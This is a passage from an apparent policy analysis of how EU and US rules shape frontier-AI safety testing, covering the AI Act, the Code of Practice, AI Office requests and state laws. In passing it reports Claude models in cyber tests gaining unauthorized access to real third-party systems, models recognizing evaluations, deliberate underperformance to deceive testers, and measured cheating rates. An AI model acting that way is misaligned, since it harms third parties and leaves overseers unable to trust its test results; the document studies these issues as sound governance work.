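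A model's ability to recognize a test probably matters less in a trial like Hong and colleagues', where people spent weeks asking ordinary questions about laboratory work and the models had few clues that they were being tested. But such trials are the slowest and most expensive tests available.

### Where tests lie closer to the harm

Predicting real-world harm from test results requires far fewer inferences for cyberattacks. A model that breaks into a computer during a test takes the same kinds of steps it would take in a crime. It can often break in without a novice's help, and a program can check whether it succeeded.

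Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how small the difference between a test and a real intrusion can be. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorized access to third parties' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. These incidents are direct evidence that skill in such tests can carry over to real computers. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

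A cyber test can provide strong evidence that a model can break into a system, but much weaker evidence of how much damage would follow. The tested models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released versions, and an exercise may have no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Access to one organization's system also reveals little about whether a model could disable a power grid and keep it disabled.

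Even so, a regulator could more easily let developers choose their own tests in cybersecurity than in biology. Suppose one developer tests its model on a simulated corporate network and another uses a collection of known software flaws. Engineers can run the same model on both tests and, if the results differ, find out which steps it failed. They can repeat the comparison in days, without recruiting hundreds of volunteers. This would give officials a common basis for comparing the evidence, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

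### From scores to estimates of risk

Some researchers are trying to make tests predict how often something will go wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They used how often the new model misbehaved as a forecast, then checked it against real use after release.

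The forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction in 92 percent of comparable cases, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The models also showed far less awareness of being tested than they did in traditional evaluations. But when Williams and colleagues scored all 20 categories together, the method did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

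An outcome duty could use forecasts like these for common problems. A regulator could set a maximum rate for some misbehavior, let developers forecast it however they liked, and penalize them if their models exceeded it in use. But officials would need access to the company's data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the most informative evidence about real-world behavior is often available only to the companies. Williams and colleagues found that public conversations gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

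The method works because misbehavior is frequent enough to count afterward. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. A form of misuse that occurred once in ten million conversations would have about an 88 percent chance of never appearing in that sample, yet a single instance might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The same rarity makes a clean safety record weak evidence.

To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, an analyst has to combine test results with estimates of everything the tests leave out. Here is a deliberately simple calculation in which only the effect of the model comes from an experiment:

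| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who attempt an attack each year (invented) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds without a model (invented) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Effect of the model on that chance (Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate) | × 0.74 | × 1.42 | × 2.62 |
| Expected time between successful attacks | About 135,000 years | About 700 years | About 4 years |

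Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, exaggerates the likely range. The calculation also uses one typical laboratory task to represent a whole attack. But it still shows which factors make the range so wide. Even if a perfect experiment established that the model's effect was exactly 1.42, the high estimate would be 10,000 times the low one, because the number of attackers and their chance of success without help would remain just as uncertain.

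The same calculation is more useful for comparing models. Two models released in the same year are available to roughly the same potential attackers, so the uncertain factors mostly cancel out. If one model doubles a novice's chance of success and another leaves it unchanged, the first adds more risk however many attackers there are. A regulator could therefore require that a new model add no more risk than existing models do. That rule would need much weaker data to support it than a fixed limit on catastrophic risk would.

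Developers can also express their estimates in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to detect. It supports this with four arguments, each of which reaches a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are at least partly independent, but they would justify much less if a single error affected several of them. The report's list of limitations includes one possible error of this kind, that models recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. A regulator could ask for percentages instead, but they would depend on the same judgments about how far to trust the tests.

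## How far EU practice has come to name methods

An outsider can trace one set of EU duties from a statute, through a code of practice, to the questions that officials now send to companies. The statute is the AI Act's *Article 55*, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk." In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health or security that could spread widely.

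### A method in the statute itself

Most of Article 55 lets developers choose their methods. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect their models against theft and attack. The testing duty is more specific, requiring developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to include adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

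A company therefore couldn't comply by giving a theoretical argument that its model is safe, however good the argument was. The legislature required a family of methods before any official wrote guidance or any auditor formed an expectation, so this requirement shouldn't be counted as drift in EU practice.

Article 55 seems to go further in its wording on protocols, which must be both standardized and state of the art, but the two requirements are hard to meet together. Testers need time to agree on a standardized protocol, while the state of the art in testing frontier models can change within months. A developer worried about biological misuse might have to choose between an established question set that is now too easy for its models and a new experiment that nobody has repeated. Neither would meet both requirements. Article 55 names no protocol, so somebody had to work out what the wording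 requires in practice.

### What a signature is worth

The Code of Practice was the first detailed answer, but descriptions of its legal effect differ. Martino Lena writes that developers sign it to create a "presumption of compliance" with the Act. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in the Code's Safety and Security chapter that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance." Under the AI Act, only meeting European harmonized standards creates that presumption, as it already does for toys. Until such a standard exists, developers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate that they comply. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

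If the Code provided a presumption of conformity, an official who thought a company's testing was poor would have to rebut it. Because the Code doesn't, the official can treat the company's adherence to every measure as good evidence and still conclude that it fell short of the Act. Signatories therefore have a reason to find out what officials want beyond the Code's text.

Signing is still valuable. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the web page for the official text, calls the Code an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance and says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency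 and copyright.

Even companies that don't sign the Code may be measured against it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply "with its three chapters another way." The Act requires less, since a company that hasn't signed must comply with the Act but not with the Code's chapters. One lawyer's phrasing is weak evidence of what the AI Office thinks, but a company that took this advice would compare its testing with the Code whether or not it had signed.

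### How the performance indicators disappeared

Independent experts wrote the Code over several drafts, during which developers complained that it was too prescriptive. The most visible concession concerned key performance indicators (KPIs), which give officials something definite to check. For example, a measure might require "rigorous" evaluations, and a KPI might require an independent team to repeat at least a tenth of them.

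The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no KPIs and warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. Instead, it "sharpened the reporting Commitments". The number of commitments for the most capable models fell from 16 in that draft to ten in the final text, although a shorter list can still contain plenty of detail.

Removing performance indicators and tightening reporting gives developers more freedom to choose their tests but requires them to explain more about the tests they choose. *From Principles to Rules* had recommended much the same division, with broad wording for evaluations and detailed rules for disclosure. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the chapter, was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, so this part of the Code looks more like a deliberate choice than drift.

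Some politicians objected to the drafts for the opposite reason. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, citing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that a legislature may not delegate the essential rules. They also pointed to the Act's broad description of systemic risk, which includes harm to democratic processes. On this reasoning, a code can add detail to the Act but can't narrow it. For instance, it could not release developers from adversarial testing, even if every developer and drafter agreed that another method was better.

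### What the Code requires of an evaluation

The Code's glossary makes it fairly easy to separate requirements from suggestions. Items listed after "including" are a minimum, while those listed after "such as" or "e.g." are only illustrations.

Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations. Developers must use methods that suit the model and the risk, and that are at least state of the art. They must also do some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behavior without a fixed list of tasks. The measure then gives examples of evaluation methods:

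- sets of questions and answers, benchmarks and other tasks
- red-teaming
- uplift studies
- simulations
- "model organisms," which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it
- substitutes for tests that would involve classified material

A signatory could leave out any of these without breaching Measure 3.2, although Article 55 would still require some adversarial testing. The measure also omits the statute's word "standardised," so on this point the voluntary Code leaves developers more choice than the binding law.

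Open-ended testing is an odd item in a list of required methods, because testers can't do it by following a script. A developer that ran only a named set of virology questions would fail this requirement, no matter how well it ran them.

The phrase "at least state-of-the-art" narrows developers' choices more than any of the examples. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice. The standard therefore depends on what other developers do. Suppose five developers test for biological misuse, and four adopt a new way of eliciting a model's abilities between January and June. The fifth developer's method could have been state of the art in January and below best practice by June, even though the rules stayed the same.

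Measure 7.6 adds to this pressure by requiring developers to update the report on a model when they have reason to think that events have materially undermined their case for its safety. One listed example is a material improvement in evaluation methods. A developer could therefore have to update the report on a model already on sale because a rival found a better way to evaluate models.

Other parts of the Code leave more room for different methods. A young science can have several competing methods at its forefront, and the glossary allows for "more innovative" ones that go beyond the state of the art. Recital (a) also accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, which would help the developer of a weak model. Under Measure 10.1, developers must be able to justify any method they rely on, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer. The Code's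 security measures, by contrast, require a developer to justify a method only when it departs from the list.

### Elicitation, evaluators and deadlines

Appendix 3 explains how developers should carry out the evaluations. They must show that a result is accurate in the test setting, that it is evidence about behavior outside the test, and that other people could reproduce it. The glossary suggests ways to show each of these, such as using large enough samples or having outsiders successfully repeat the evaluation, but developers can choose which to use.

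Appendix 3.2 sets a narrow outcome-based duty for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. The developer's testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must also give the model tools like those it will have in ordinary use. They can choose their methods, though the appendix mentions more computing time per answer, better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools). It also requires techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly.

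Whether a developer has matched its attackers depends on who the attackers are, and under Measure 2.2 the developer writes the risk scenarios itself. One company might assume a student working alone for a weekend, while another might assume a funded group with its own programmers. The second company would have to do far more elicitation to meet the same requirement. An official who wanted comparable results would probably start by telling both companies which attacker to assume, which the Code does not do.

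The appendix is more specific about people and time. It lists three indicative qualifications for members of an evaluation team: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and respected evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. It also gives 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods, which is more specific than the vague promises of access for external evaluators that Charnock and colleagues had complained about. A developer that allowed only two days would have to explain why its case was unusual.

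The Code comes close to requiring external evaluators. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must bring in qualified outsiders unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or they looked for evaluators early and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that followed this example and the Code's example of 20 business days for testing would spend eight weeks on the two steps.

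The participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also worked for eight weeks, and the results took months longer. A developer that treats 20 days as the normal length of an evaluation will find automated tests much easier to schedule than a study like that. The 20-day figure can have this effect even if it is only an example and no drafter prefers quizzes, because a manager planning a release can put it straight into a calendar.

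The most exact figure in the testing rules is a reporting minimum in Measure 7.3, which requires at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are meant to help officials interpret the scores. Five are enough to show what the tasks looked like but too few to find rare problems. If a model cheated in 10 percent of its attempts, five random samples would have about a 41 percent chance of including at least one case. If it cheated in 1 percent, the chance would be about 5 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing cheating at the 1 percent rate.

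### An exemption that depends on benchmarks

Appendix 2 comes closest to making a particular kind of test necessary. It lets a developer skip some of the Code's most expensive steps if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer then does not need external evaluators for the risk in question, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also does not have to make the regular six-month updates to the model's report.

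The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full assessment. The developer must know it well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must create no materially different way for the harm to happen, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. On relevant "light-weight benchmarks" that are at least state of the art, none of the new model's scores may exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error.

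Under this last condition, a developer with no benchmark scores would not qualify for the exemption, even with an excellent uplift study.

Because a model must stay under the limit on all benchmarks, each added benchmark makes it more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as its reference model, and the developer sets the margin so that such a model has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit on any one benchmark. If the errors are independent, the model has about an 86 percent chance of staying under the limit on all of three benchmarks, but only about a 60 percent chance on all of ten (0.95 to the tenth power). Under the Code, developers are to leave a safety margin and ignore minor increases in capability that add no material risk, but a developer that wants the exemption still has a reason to run few benchmarks.

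If officials noticed developers choosing the three most convenient benchmarks, they might name the ones that count. The exemption would then depend on specific tests rather than a family of tests. The AI Office has not announced such a list. The exemption is more useful for smaller models and modest updates than at the frontier, because a developer's most capable new model will usually outscore its predecessors.

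### What officials have asked for

Before August 2026, the AI Office could not fine anyone under these rules and worked mainly by talking to developers. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which the AI Office helps developers improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and planned to keep using them once the AI Office could impose penalties.

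The dialogues are private, which limits what outsiders can conclude from published documents. An expectation could form in the dialogues without any published rule, as one did at the London Stock Exchange. If an AI Office official told three developers in turn that their biological evaluations looked weak without an uplift study, the advice would influence all three but would not appear in any guidance.

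Developers also meet the AI Office as a group in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs and which aims to make the application of the Code more coherent. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the July 17 meeting, the Office explained how developers could study the real use of a released model to supplement tests done before release. The meeting also covered the "marginal-risk" clauses in some safety frameworks. Under such a clause, a developer may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has already deployed something potentially unsafe. The Office said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

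That second point narrows what a developer may count as acceptable risk. It supplies a little of the criterion missing from the outcome duty but does not change the test. The advice on studying real use is closer to naming a method, though Measure 3.5 already requires some monitoring after release and lists eleven ways to do it. A meeting like this also lets competitors hear together what officials find useful, directly from the officials rather than through consultants.

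Formal enforcement began soon afterward. Mätzler reports that on August 24 the AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information," with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most capable models. According to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of them may have received only copyright questions. In Euractiv's French-language news report *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen says that the safety requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, and that others were already in close dialogue with the Commission.

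The Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. Virkkunen said it was also interested in how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after public release. A company has to answer such a request, and can eventually be fined if it doesn't, but it does not have to change anything in response.

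But questions also show what the person asking considers important. A developer asked how much access its evaluators get will reasonably conclude that "very little" is a bad answer. Mätzler's article, published on December 2, presents the requests as a guide to the Office's expectations. Lawyers had therefore begun turning the questions into advice within about three months. Nobody has yet shown that a developer changed its evaluations as a result.

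The AI Office can also run its own tests. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how developers must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Such tests could eventually influence developers more than any request for information. If the Commission used one biological evaluation on every model it examined, developers would want to run that evaluation first to avoid a surprise, and they could come to consider it essential even if the Act did not require it. However, the procedure is only months old, and the Act covers access and process rather than the choice of test.

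### Scoring the people who test

The AI Office's most detailed public work is on who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued on June 12, invited experts to help set requirements for external evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission sought people with experience of high-quality evaluations, such as red-teaming, uplift studies and tests that examine a model's internal workings.

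At the workshop on July 15, the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21, describes the aim as a scoring system for evaluators, or at least parts of such a system. Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria, including on financial and management independence. The Office says the accompanying report reflects its current view, which may change as the field develops.

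Scoring evaluators could influence which tests developers use, even though a score would not prescribe any test, because evaluators have specialties. A firm that is good at probing cyber capabilities will propose cyber tests, and one that has built its own question set will want to use it. If only six organizations scored well enough to be a safe choice, most developers would hire from those six, and the same methods would spread among developers, much as Black suspected happened through consultants in British finance. The effect would depend on how many organizations score well and how much they differ, and the Office could limit it by giving good scores to evaluators with unusual methods.

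The AI Office is considering whether to extend this approach to evaluators who work inside a company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of November 27 announces an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. It asks what access these evaluators should have, how long they should stay, what they should be free to publish and who might grade them. The call came eleven days after OpenAI named its four embedded assessors and about six weeks after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR.

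In this case the regulator followed the companies. The Office's call seeks opinions on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations," a phrase that could bring these evaluations within what signatories have already promised, though the Office has not said that it does. The Office also asks which risks embedded evaluation would be bad at assessing, so it does not seem to assume that every developer needs it.

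### A checklist for the organization chart

The most detailed expectations concern management. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to say who is responsible for systemic risk, and it contains a small safe harbor of its own. Samwald and colleagues set out an arrangement that, if it suits the developer's risks, creates a presumption that the developer has fulfilled the measure:

- A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management.
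- The executives who run research or products own the risks that those activities create.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks that the system is adequate.

Smaller companies may use simpler versions. A large developer could organize itself differently and still meet the measure, but it would have to show that its own structure worked.

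The checklist the European Commission published in October builds on this measure. The study containing it covers the whole commitment on responsibility and resources, but concentrates on Measure 8.1 because its wording needed the most clarification. The study only makes recommendations, which a developer can reject without breaching anything.

However, under recital (i) of the Code, signatories are to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the Office adopted the checklist as guidance, or issued guidance on evaluations, it would affect the meaning of commitments that companies had already signed. The Office could therefore make the Code considerably more specific without reopening the negotiations that removed the performance indicators.

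### Advice and scorecards from outside

Some of the pressure on developers comes from documents with no legal force. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) is an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) on what benchmarks can contribute. Officials could easily draw names from a study like this if they ever want a list for Appendix 2, but like other JRC publications, it does not represent the Commission's policy. Staff of the AI Office and the JRC have also published on how evaluations can be informative about risk without becoming an excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

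Outside groups can make an optional technique look compulsory. In *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, assesses eight companies against Appendix 3.2 by checking which elicitation measures each has reported for one recent model. The paper describes the appendix as requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, and correctly presents techniques such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples. But an assessor needs specific measures to look for, and the examples are the obvious choice. A company that used an unlisted technique could easily come out worse than one that mentioned every item on the list.

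A regulator would care about these details because the same model can get very different scores depending on how attempts are counted. The institute notes that Anthropic gave some results as "pass@5," which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model that solves a task 20 percent of the time would score about 67 percent on this measure, but only 20 percent if it were allowed one attempt. The Code lets developers use either measure, provided the elicitation is at least as good as a likely attacker's and the developer explains the scoring.

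Four of the eight companies (Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) had not signed the Code, according to the Commission's list, yet the institute held them to the Code's standard. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had suggested that the chapter might become a minimum standard that shapes expectations of frontier developers worldwide. The institute's assessment is a small example of this, although a bad score from a nonprofit has much milder consequences for a company than an adverse finding by the Commission.

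### Specificity and legal force

The table sorts items by the four degrees of specificity, from a required process to a single named test. Some items fall outside this scale because they specify a result or are only requests for information.

| Item | What it specifies | Degree | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55, testing duty | Standardized, state-of-the-art protocols; adversarial testing | Family of methods | Binding law |
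| Measure 3.2 | State-of-the-art evaluations with some open-ended testing | Family of methods | Commitment by signatories |
| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker's | Narrow result; techniques open | Commitment by signatories |
| Appendix 3.4, time | 20 business days for most evaluations | Process | Example inside a commitment |
| Appendix 3.4, staff | A PhD, a respected method or three years' work | Process | Indicative |
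| Appendix 3.5 | External evaluators | Process | Commitment with exceptions |
| Measure 7.3 | Five random samples per evaluation | Reporting format | Commitment by signatories |
| Appendix 2 | Benchmark comparison with a reference model | Family of methods | Condition of an exemption |
| Measure 8.1 | Who oversees, owns, monitors and checks risk | Process | Commitment, with a safe harbor |
| Taskforce, July 2026 | Marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional cases | Limit on acceptable risk | View of the AI Office |
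| Requests of August 24, 2026 | Answers about security, access and monitoring | Information only | Developers must answer |
| Scoring of evaluators | Qualifications and independence | Process | Proposal |
| Checklist for Measure 8.1 | Details of risk management roles | Process | Recommendation in a study |
| Embedded evaluation workshop | Access, duration and publication | Family of methods | Consultation |
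| Vanschoren's study | Use of safety benchmarks | Family of methods | None |
| Future of Life Institute's assessment | Reported elicitation measures | Family of methods | None |

No item in the table requires a single named test. The items with the most legal force mostly require a process or a family of methods, and the exact numbers concern time and reporting. The most specific recent work covers evaluators and management roles, which are also the easiest to define without first agreeing on how to measure catastrophic risk or what an independent evaluator should find.

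### Whether developers' methods have converged

The available evidence suggests that developers' evaluations still differ a good deal, whereas we would expect them to look increasingly alike if the Code had already become a set of required methods. GovAI's October report, published after enforcement began, found biological evaluations hard to compare. Martino Lena complains that developers still decide for themselves which information is relevant and how to describe it. In her view, a company can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little. She thinks the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, which is nearly the opposite of dictating methods.

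This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that companies can no longer choose their tests. It is weaker evidence about the future, because developers have faced possible fines for only four months and a company that designed its evaluations in 2025 would need time to replace them.

Outsiders also see only part of what developers submit. Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office receives each model report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. If the full reports began to look alike, the AI Office would notice well before anyone else.

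Even if companies use similar methods, the Code may not be the cause. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily. Where the two overlap, a company that follows the Code may just be continuing what it already did. The drafters wanted signatories to use the best existing methods, so some overlap was inevitable.

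External evaluation meets two of the three conditions for a de facto method prescription, since the Code describes it and a signatory that omits it has to justify the omission. The third condition, that companies use it for that reason, is less clear, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited outsiders in on terms that go beyond what the Code requires. The scoring system may provide better evidence of a developer's motive if the AI Office starts to publish scores and the developer then replaces an evaluator whose work it valued with a higher-scoring one.

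## Safe harbors, audits and the standard of care in US law

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier developers, and no federal agency has a statutory role like the AI Office's. Developers are subject to a few state laws and to pledges they made at the White House, and courts can award damages against them after an accident. Any gradual shift toward required methods would therefore have to come mainly from judges, auditors and the lawyers who advise companies.

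### How courts would fill in "reasonable care"

California nearly enacted an outcome duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but signed SB 53 a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter bill.

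Because "reasonable care" is not a specific test, SB 1047 listed factors for a court to weigh, none of which would have been conclusive. They included how good the developer's written safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, though these would not have been conclusive either.

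The comparison with rivals could still have had a strong effect. If four of five developers ran uplift studies and the fifth spent its money on testing safeguards instead, a lawyer for the victims of an attack could tell the jury that every other company had run a study. The fifth developer would then have to persuade people with no scientific training that its own approach was better. Its lawyers would anticipate this years earlier and recommend a study, whatever its scientists thought.

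Ordinary negligence law creates a similar incentive without any special statute. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If an uplift study costs $20 million and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the study is worth running if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. No jury could work out whether it does, because plausible estimates of the risk itself can differ by a factor of tens of thousands, but it is much easier to prove what other companies did.

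But following custom is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand considered two tugs that had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still found the tugs unfit, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By that reasoning, a developer that ran only the tests its rivals ran could still lose. American courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors, whose customary practice usually sets the standard. If courts treated AI developers like doctors, developers would have a much stronger reason to copy each other.

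Courts may take a long time to choose between these approaches, because catastrophes are rare and companies often settle. Until then, the pressure comes from lawyers' guesses about what a jury would think.

### Orders specific enough to enforce

Data security law shows how courts can push a regulator from a broad duty toward specific methods. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has long held that companies must take reasonable steps to protect personal data. After a file with details of about 9,300 people leaked from LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order because it gave LabMD so little instruction that no court could have decided whether the company had obeyed.

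In 2020 the FTC announced that its new orders had become more specific, partly because of this ruling. They still required a general security program but added safeguards such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. Each order binds only the company it names, but lawyers for other companies read the orders for signs of what the FTC expects. The safeguards also leave some choice of method. A company ordered to encrypt data, for example, can choose which cipher to use.

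Something similar could happen to a frontier developer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In American courts, an injunction must generally describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. A judge who sided with Florida would therefore have to define a guardrail and decide who counts as independent. Other developers would then know at least one set of guardrails that a court had accepted.

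### Disclosure in California and New York

After SB 1047 failed, state legislators turned away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the most significant later bills, in California, New York and Michigan, focused more on transparency. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53's sponsor wanted to use disclosure and reporting to achieve much the same goals he had sought through direct mandates.

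SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets risk thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The law imposes a management duty and leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

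According to the legislative digest at CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices." The developer only has to describe its approach, so if it considered a popular virology test worthless, it could say so and leave the test out. But every developer has to publish a description, and readers can easily notice when one ignores a standard that the others follow. The frameworks also give a victims' lawyer evidence of industry custom that would otherwise take months to extract from competitors.

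SB 53 also gives developers a reason to avoid naming methods. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that promises an uplift study with 100 volunteers before every release violates the law if it releases a model before finishing the study, while a promise to use "appropriate evaluations" is almost impossible to break. This incentive could explain Anthropic's decision to stop naming its decisive evaluations, though there are other explanations.

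Both effects of the fines are likely to be small. In the earlier example, a developer had a 10 percent chance of a fine if it used its own method and a 2 percent chance if it used a named one. With a maximum fine of $1 million, choosing the named method would reduce the expected fine by only $80,000, compared with €48 million under the AI Act. The threat of a lawsuit after an accident probably matters more.

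New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had an outcome duty that barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the ban with duties close to California's. The main one, as Davis Polk (2026) summarizes it, is to implement, publish and follow a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

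A demand for more specific rules led New York to drop its outcome duty. The drift argument depends on officials keeping the broad duty and filling in the details, but politicians can also decide that a duty is too vague to enact.

New York may add detail to its RAISE Act later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity regulation for those industries requires yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at login. A company's own head of information security can approve an equivalent to the login rule in writing, without first persuading an official. If the new office wrote similar rules for AI, it would openly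 prescribe families of methods, with generous room for equivalents.

California may also go beyond disclosure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report that Governor Newsom commissioned and released on November 18. The report proposes independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on its recommendations starting in January.

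### Safe harbors that name a framework

Some state laws protect companies that follow a named framework, usually NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. These laws mostly deal with harms other than catastrophe.

The Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI systems with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. A company has a defense if it discovers a violation itself, for example through red-teaming or user feedback. It can also rely on an internal review, but only if it substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognized framework. A company that found the violation by red-teaming would not need to follow NIST's framework.

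Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 while politicians and companies argued over how to narrow it. As first enacted, it gave a defense to a company that proved it had found and corrected a violation and had otherwise complied with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or something substantially equivalent.

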